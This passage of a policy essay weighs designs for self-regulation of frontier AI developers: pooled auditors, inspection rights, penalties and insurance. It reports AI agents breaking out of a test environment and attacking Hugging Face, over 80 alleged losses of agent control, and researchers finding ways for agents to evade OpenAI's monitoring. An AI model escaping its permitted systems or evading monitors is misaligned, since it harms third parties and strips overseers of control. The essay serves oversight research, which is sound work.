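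These are well-known people with careers outside the AI companies. As with Asbof's choice of ASA chairs, the safeguard would depend on the companies' good judgement unless SAFA's constitution gave the choice to someone else. Of the two people mentioned for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and could seek certification as an auditor. Few people know enough to do this job, and most of them have some tie to a developer, a tester or the government.

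SAFA would turn developers' existing safety promises into specific practices and write rules for testing models before release and reporting incidents. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint body for safety standards, the Frontier Model Forum, but the planners want SAFA to have more power than the Forum to implement its standards. Under the Joint Commitment, by contrast, a company can keep its promise by setting itself an easy standard in January and meeting it.

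**Coverage.** SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier" and so need assessment. 李 reports that the working group does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, in the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models passed some threshold of capability. Different companies have so far accepted different arrangements:

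| Company | Planning SAFA | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Refused in 2025 |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Meta signed only the agreement that lets each company write its own rules. That is consistent with Zuckerberg's reported remarks against outside regulation, and with the tendency of voluntary schemes to miss the firms that least want to join.

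The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but several members doubt that it has the resources to test the most complex models and want to add tests of their own. With its own testers, SAFA would have a means of finding breaches that IPSO never had. If it only certified auditors, it would depend on what they chose to report, and they would depend on what developers showed them.

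The Joint Commitment relies first on each company's own safety team. That team will know far more than any outsider, but its members depend on the company for their jobs. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July. Executives had called for faster testing. Nobody outside OpenAI could act on the staff's warning.

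**Sanctions and backstop.** Stan reports that SAFA's planners have not set out its enforcement powers. The Joint Commitment has no penalties. When reporters asked Trump who would deal with harmful uses, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, the agency that makes advertisers take NAD's recommendations seriously. The omission may have been careless. The FTC could in principle treat a company's false public claim about its audits as deceptive, because the agency's power over deceptive practices does not depend on the Joint Commitment.

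Washington is considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Zuckerberg described it to reporters as "a start".

### The argument over an AI version

The best practical argument for an industry body is that the government is short of people who can do the work. CAISI lost its director after three months, and the companies can pay for staff and computers that a small federal office cannot. An industry body can also revise its standards quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. A statute with detailed technical tests might become outdated just as easily.

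These two arguments support letting the industry pay for and staff the testing, but not letting it have the final say on whether its own body is doing the job. FINRA has industry money, specialist staff and a federal agency over it, and Hassabis originally asked for the same combination.

Cato, a libertarian think-tank that usually opposes new regulation, responded fairly warmly to the Joint Commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

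Critics disagree about what is wrong. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that risks would fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change to the race between developers. He objects that the companies make decisions whose harms fall on the public. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, asking "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Stricter rules would address Pascal's concern but could make Gomez's worse if only the three largest developers could afford to follow them. The history of the Comics Code gives some support to Gomez's concern.

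A third criticism comes from an anonymous participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who doubted that organisations like SAFA solve the problem and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern. In the terms used for the media bodies, this criticism is that SAFA would mainly provide legitimacy. The published plans cannot refute it because they do not yet require developers to do anything against their will.

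A stronger version of SAFA would also raise a constitutional question. American courts have generally let private bodies exercise regulatory power only where a government agency stays in control. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private authority that Congress had set up to regulate horse racing, because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

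A purely voluntary SAFA would not have this problem, since it would exercise no power from the state. If Congress made membership compulsory, it would also need to put an agency in charge. So lawmakers could not easily give SAFA FINRA's authority over firms without an agency in the SEC's role, even if the companies asked them to.

### Could the three developers lawfully agree?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, so antitrust law applies to whatever they agree through SAFA. Some of the planned work looks fairly safe, because rivals can usually share a format for incident reports or agree on what a competent auditor has to know without reducing what they sell. An agreement not to release models above some level of capability before a certain date would be riskier, because customers could argue that competitors had agreed to limit supply. The companies would answer that the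 delay was for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

The other danger is that companies use standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic pipe, which the main American electrical code did not yet allow. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. The proposal to allow it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that their effort to influence a private safety code was not immune from antitrust law. The steel companies also had safety arguments against plastic. A developer of open-source models that failed a SAFA standard, and then lost customers or cloud services because of it, would have reason to study that case when considering an antitrust claim.

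A 2004 statute gives standards organisations some relief from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition, and an organisation that has notified the government pays single damages if it loses, rather than the usual triple. To qualify, the organisation must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, and offer due process and appeals. A group limited to three developers would struggle to meet those conditions. The protection also does not extend to the companies that take part in the organisation.

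Federal supervision would give developers far more antitrust protection. For decades the New York Stock Exchange's members agreed on fixed commissions, ordinarily one of the clearest antitrust violations. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that they were immune because the SEC had authority over the rates. A federal supervisor for SAFA could therefore protect developers from antitrust liability as well as oversee them, and a joint pause on risky releases might require one. The current administration is unlikely to offer much informal reassurance. Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, ran the FTC when it restricted Omnicom's freedom to join advertising boycotts.

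### The laws that already bind developers

SAFA and the Joint Commitment are voluntary, but the largest developers already have legal duties in California and Europe, and New York's law is about to take effect.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
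| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish or report, or breaks its own framework.

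That last duty gives legal force to rules that a company wrote for itself. If a developer that signed the Joint Commitment put its promise of an outside audit into its published framework and then dropped the audit, California could sue, although the White House could do nothing. The drawback is that a developer can avoid this risk by promising less, though it would have to do so in public.

New York's act requires much the same but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. The penalties in both states are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so the fine alone would deter little, although a lawsuit might still damage the developer's reputation or expose embarrassing documents.

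European fines can be much larger. For the same developer, 3% of turnover is $900 million. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate models itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Its safety chapter asks the makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, let outside evaluators test the model in most cases, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

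The EU system is the closest thing in AI to co-regulation, and its parts resemble those of British broadcast advertising regulation more than anything planned in Washington. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so there is no track record yet to show how it will use that power.

Courts can also hold AI companies accountable. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously, Duball reports. California also sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant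 and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits come after the harm, but unlike the Joint Commitment, they can force a company to hand over its records.

In the first week of June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Neither has become law. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and Johnson described consensus in the House as "elusive". The threat of legislation that pushed British publishers and American game makers to regulate themselves is therefore weak in Washington, and somewhat stronger in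 Sacramento, Albany and Brussels.

### What outside reviewers have found

Developers have already allowed some outside review without SAFA or a statute requiring it. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it did not intend.

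In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

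Anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have learned that the risk was low, but reading both also showed that this judgement may stop being true as models improve, which is much more useful for deciding what to do next. The PCC's second inquiry into phone hacking, which relied on letters from the editor it was investigating, provided nothing comparable.

Two days later METR published a test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks on it with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model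 misalignment* (2026). The timing suggests that the review helped, though OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in and had other reasons to act.

Both companies chose to let METR review them. METR could not have demanded the withheld examples from Anthropic, made OpenAI change its monitoring, or delayed a release by either company. The companies that most need review may be those that never ask for it. The auditors whom the six signatories are due to hire by 31 December will be in the same position as METR, with the added difficulty that the companies they review will be their clients.

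## Which design features would constrain AI developers

Outsiders can always complain about an advertisement because it has to reach the public to work, but much of what an AI developer does never leaves the company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking an internal test. OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models involved was a research prototype it never intended to release. A body like the ESRB, which reviews products before they go on sale, would not have seen that prototype.

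Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them what went wrong. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents.

The ASA can have a misleading advertisement taken down, which usually ends the harm. Some AI harms are as easy to stop, as when OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the break-in. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, or retrieve stolen data from everyone who has copied it. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that AI rules therefore have to apply before release, because a court may not work out what happened until the damage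 is permanent.

The rules are also unsettled. The ASA can ask the posture-belt company for a clinical trial because doctors broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, but nobody has an equivalent test of whether a model is safe. The Council on Foreign Relations article on a FINRA-style regulator points out that models soon reach top scores on the standard benchmarks, and that a certificate means little for a system that keeps changing. Meanwhile, developers write their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

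The small number of AI developers would make them harder to discipline but much easier to monitor. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have about a dozen. Each of them could afford to fight a ruling in court or lobby against the regulator, and the departure of one would leave a large gap in the regulator's coverage. However, an AI body could keep inspectors at every member, whereas Bernard Madoff could hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly argues that governments can follow frontier AI development without hiring many more people.

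### Nine features, ranked by evidence

Experiments rank first as evidence, followed by comparisons between similar firms, repeated measurements, case histories and untested arguments. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on a media self-regulator, so the best evidence for some features comes from other industries. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled experiment on pollution auditors in India.

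| Rank | Feature | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pooled funding, with auditors the developer doesn't choose | Randomised trial in another industry |
| 2 | Inspection rights and duties to disclose | Chemical companies before and after outside certification, compared with non-members |
| 3 | Published breach prevalence | Thirteen years of FTC undercover shopping, with no comparison group |
| 4 | Compulsory membership or refusal of service | Histories of film, comics, games and broadcasting |
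| 5 | An agency that must answer referrals | Counts of what advertisers did after NAD referred them |
| 6 | Outside control of rules and appointments | Documents and reviews, mostly about the British press |
| 7 | A low threshold for investigations | The record of one body, IPSO |
| 8 | Penalties scaled to the gain | Economic theory, which no media body has tried |
| 9 | Outside review with power to withdraw recognition | One recognised press regulator, which has never lost its status |

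A low rank means few people have tried the feature, and it may still matter a great deal. Penalties rank eighth, for example, but a body without them could do little about a determined developer.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the dirtiest industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that they skipped some of them. Over two years, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to a random half of 473 plants and pay them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers re-measured a sample of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

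Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely put a plant below the legal limit. Auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to do this, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment are each due to hire their own auditor by the end of December, as firms in Gujarat used to do. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Unlike the ASA's levy, such a fund could not hide which companies pay. But if the fund's constitution or a statute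 made the formula binding, a company could not cut its payment after a bad report. IPSO's five-year budget lacked that protection.

The main objection is that the money would still come from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that no AI company pay for defining what counts as safe, and that industry money go to shared testing tools instead. This split looks sensible because writing standards costs far less than running tests. But standard-setting would then need another donor, and Impress's dependence on the Mosley charity shows that a donor can bring problems too.

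A more technical objection is that checkers can re-measure a chimney's emissions but not an AI system's safety. They could still repeat parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a company's monitoring was running on a given day. They would have to do so because Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as one package, so a fund that copied the central pool but left out the unannounced visits might achieve much less.

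### Seeing inside the company

The PCC asked newspapers about phone hacking by letter and learned only what editors chose to tell it. The ESRB required publishers to disclose a game's content but still missed the Hot Coffee scene. An AI body would need the right to inspect developers directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and staff for interviews. Audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible.

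Developers can fairly object that inspectors might leak secrets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with early access to every leading model would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, though foreign spies already have reason to target the companies themselves.

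A right to ask for documents may also achieve little. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the state alleges that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI calls its response to the break-in "extensive and transparent", and no court has ruled on the dispute. Inspectors who could log in to a company's incident records would not have to wait for a court ruling.

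Inspectors also need people to tell them where to look. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems well. That knowledge is a good reason to protect employees who report problems. FINRA opened a whistleblower office after the Madoff fraud, and California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees. An AI oversight body could add a reporting channel that bypasses employees' managers.

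### Measuring how often rules are broken

Shops sold fewer violent games to children while the FTC kept sending in undercover shoppers and publishing the results. An AI body could similarly have outside assessors draw a random sample of a developer's internal agent runs each month and check each one against a few fixed rules. The rules could require, for example, that the agent stayed within the systems it had permission to use and that monitoring was on.

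If assessors check 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no breaches, they can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of drawing 3,000 clean runs is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A developer with ten million agent runs a month could still have up to about 10,000 breaches a month.

Sampling can show whether a developer's controls work day to day and whether they are getting better or worse, but it cannot show that the developer is safe, because a single breach could be a catastrophe. Assessors would need other tests, designed to provoke rare failures, to learn about the worst cases. Companies might press for a looser definition of a breach once the figures became public. The FTC avoided that problem by choosing the test itself.

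### Keeping developers in

Thomas proposes that Congress require every AI company above set thresholds to join a self-regulatory body, as securities brokers must join FINRA. The thresholds could include computing power, revenue and research spending. The body would be the Frontier Model Forum, which already includes every major American developer except xAI, and a new federal agency would oversee it.

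Critics of compulsory membership fear that the largest companies would write rules to keep out smaller ones. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train, so compliance costs would not stop anyone who could afford to compete. That addresses the cost of compliance, but not rules that ban a whole type of product, such as models with published weights. The Comics Code hurt EC much more by banning the comics EC sold than by imposing compliance costs.

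Without a statute, suppliers such as cloud companies could enforce the scheme by refusing to rent computers to developers outside it, much as Sony refuses unrated games. But Google has its own cloud and designs its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in leading developers. Nvidia's chief executive reportedly opposed even the plan for a joint public-private body. A joint refusal by these companies would carry the antitrust risk that ended several media schemes. *Beyond Training* also points out that industry bodies have no power over someone who runs an open model on their own hardware.

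British broadcasters follow Advertising Standards Authority rulings because their licences require it. A law could similarly require cloud companies to check that a developer belongs to a self-regulatory council before renting it very large amounts of computing power. This would answer the antitrust objection and resolve most of the conflict of interest, but not the problem of open models.

### An agency that has to answer

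A referral to the FTC often led advertisers to comply with NAD, but the FTC could decline a case for lack of resources. An AI statute could name an agency and require it to publish, within, say, 60 days, whether it will act on a referral and why.

A short-staffed or politically pressured agency might respond to every referral by publishing a refusal to act. Also sending each referral to state attorneys general, as NAD has begun to do, reduces the damage. California, for example, opened its case against OpenAI without waiting for the federal government.

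### Who writes the rules and when to investigate

At IPSO, publishers own the code and can veto changes to the regulations. Thomas would give each AI company a seat on the board, add independent directors whom the supervising agency approves, and let the agency overrule the board on rules and enforcement. The independent directors should hold a majority, as the SEC requires of FINRA.

Developers would object that outsiders are too slow and know too little. FINRA avoids delay on minor rule changes by putting them into effect as soon as it publishes them, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major rewrites go out for public comment first. An AI body with the same arrangement could update a testing benchmark within days. The companies could supply technical knowledge by lending staff to the committees that draft the rules, so long as outsiders had the final vote.

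An outside majority can also weaken over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and the same rule would suit board members. Some industry influence is probably unavoidable. Even the EU's AI Act relies heavily on codes that companies help to shape, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

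A body also needs to be able to start an investigation without much evidence, since gathering evidence is the purpose of investigating. IPSO's "serious and systemic" test shows the problem with setting a higher threshold. For AI, one loss of control over an agent could automatically trigger a short inquiry. This might lead companies to report fewer incidents, but the body could reduce that temptation by not penalizing companies at the inquiry stage if they reported promptly, and by heavily penalizing any that hid an incident. The workload seems manageable. OpenAI's 80 or so incidents are far fewer than the 383 formal investigations the ASA opened in 2025, although each AI inquiry would take much longer.

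### Penalties that match the gain

Suppose a developer could gain $1 billion by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early. If the chance of being caught and punished is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

The maximum penalties in current law are mostly far smaller. The figures below are for a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue.

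| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 1.6 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 4,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 1,330 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $900 million | 5 |

Only the European fine is close to large enough, but at $900 million it would not deter this developer from a breach worth $1 billion, even if detection were certain. With a 25% chance of detection, it would deter breaches worth up to $225 million.

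The smallest figure in the table could be larger than it looks, because a court decides what counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting each misleading communication as a violation. A court that counted each user a company misled could reach 1.6 million violations fairly quickly.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That remedy grows with the profit, but it can't deter violations on its own. A company with a 25% chance of having to give back $1 billion in profit still expects to keep $750 million on average.

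Better inspection reduces the penalty needed. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 80%, any penalty above $1.25 billion would be enough. Delay is another option, and it costs the developer more when early release is worth more. In the same example, a suspension of more than four months would cost over $4 billion if each month were worth $1 billion. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found that no institution could make a frontier developer delay or withdraw a model. Since August, the European Commission has been able to order a model withdrawn from the European market.

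Suspending a model that millions of people use would punish those users as well as the developer. A body could instead delay the developer's next release, which nobody depends on yet. A harder objection is that a four-month pause might let a foreign competitor overtake the company. Lawmakers who took that risk seriously would probably prefer a large fine or more inspectors to a long suspension.

### Withdrawing recognition

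*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American non-profit that inspects the firms auditing public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also review SAFA every two or three years and withdraw recognition if SAFA had become too lenient.

Most British newspapers have done without recognition and lost little by it, so recognition would need to come with something that AI developers want, perhaps protection from antitrust law. If companies could lawfully agree on joint safety limits only while their body had recognition, each would have a reason to stop the body from becoming too weak. Withdrawing recognition could still become a threat that nobody carries out, like IPSO's fines, so the reviewer should also be able to publish a list of faults with a deadline for fixing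 them.

### The Hugging Face break-in under three systems

California's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own, according to the programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and told the public the next day.

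A body like IPSO would have waited for a complaint. Hugging Face, the victim, could not have named OpenAI in one until 20 July. It might not have complained even then, because it was working with OpenAI, and its chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. A campaign group could perhaps have complained. The body would have asked OpenAI for its account and relied mainly on the reply. It might well have upheld the complaint and required OpenAI to publish the ruling.

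A fine would have been unlikely. One break-in is serious, but to impose one the body would also have had to show that the failures were systemic. The best evidence was the list of more than 80 incidents, most of them unpublished, which the body could have obtained only through an investigation that it needed the list to justify. OpenAI had also already promised better safeguards, and IPSO accepted similar promises from the Jewish Chronicle.

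**A body like NAD** would have needed a competitor to bring the case. Fortune (2026) reported that within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details from OpenAI, but rivals with incidents of their own might have feared a challenge in return. NAD also judges only what companies claim and has no power over how they run their tests. A rival could have challenged OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards, and OpenAI would then have had to prove them, which is a real strength of the NAD system. If OpenAI had lost, though, it could have complied by making fewer claims about safety, without changing how it tested models. If it had refused to comply, NAD would have referred it to the FTC, which might or might not have acted.

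A body with all nine features could have intervened before the attack. According to Smalley, California alleges that OpenAI ignored clear signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping from the test environment. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have had to report the first escape, or an employee could have done so, and either report would have opened an inquiry. Inspectors could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the test until they had checked how well the agents were isolated.

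That might not have prevented the attack. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so inspectors could have approved the environment too. The inspectors would have had a better chance of noticing that nobody was watching the agents closely enough.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, the body could have told every member to search its records immediately. OpenAI might have recognised its agents up to four days sooner. The attack was already over, so earlier recognition would mainly have helped the owners of accounts on other services that the agents had used. A legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference here, because OpenAI went public a day after linking the attack to its agents.

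The larger gains would have come afterwards. OpenAI itself commissioned an outside report and published its own technical report on 26 August, but had still not disclosed some matters at that point (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Under the nine-feature system, the body would have chosen the investigators, who would have seen all the incidents, and it could have set a penalty to match the gain. If proper isolation would have delayed OpenAI's next release by a week worth $250 million, and the chance of a penalty was 50%, the fine would need to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would come to $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant.

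If OpenAI had refused to pay, the agency would have had to state its response publicly. In reality, California sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It may be right about the other labs, and if so, a body that inspected all of them would also have been fairer to OpenAI.

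### Private verifiers and insurers

Some proposals would not rely on a single industry body. Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and each developer could choose its certifier. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Nobody knows yet which safety standards work best, which is a good reason to try several at once.

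*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers. A similar California bill failed.

Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would pick the most lenient verifier, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters answer that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. But to tell reliably which verifiers were too lenient, the state would need much of the expertise it had hoped to hire. The Gujarat trial supports Weil's worry and suggests that randomly assigning each developer to one of several verifiers would partly fix the problem. The verifiers would no longer compete for customers, but the state could still compare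 their methods.

Weil prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge more for anything it can't examine. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were paying for electrical fires. The government would only need to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

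Insurance works less well for the largest risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more to lose than an auditor, and Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect such risks. Thomas says that private insurers cover nuclear plants for only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and that cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure. Some insurers are pulling back from AI, as the title of CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* indicates.

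*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer through which AI developers would insure one another. It would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Dattani and both co-authors work for an AI insurance company, so they have an interest in the idea. But a mutual would give each member a financial reason to find out about a rival's carelessness, because members would share the losses. Press regulation lacked this incentive, since a newspaper lost little money when a rival hacked phones.

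A mutual insurer of a dozen developers would still be an industry body, and its members might agree to keep both premiums and standards low. A single disaster might also cost more than all of them could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that extreme risks may need government support as well as a mutual. A proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay.

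The Hugging Face case shows another limit of insurance. The break-in was a warning of something much worse, but the damage was modest, so an insurer would have paid only a small claim. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Thomas doubts that the law could define a near miss quickly enough to keep up with the technology.
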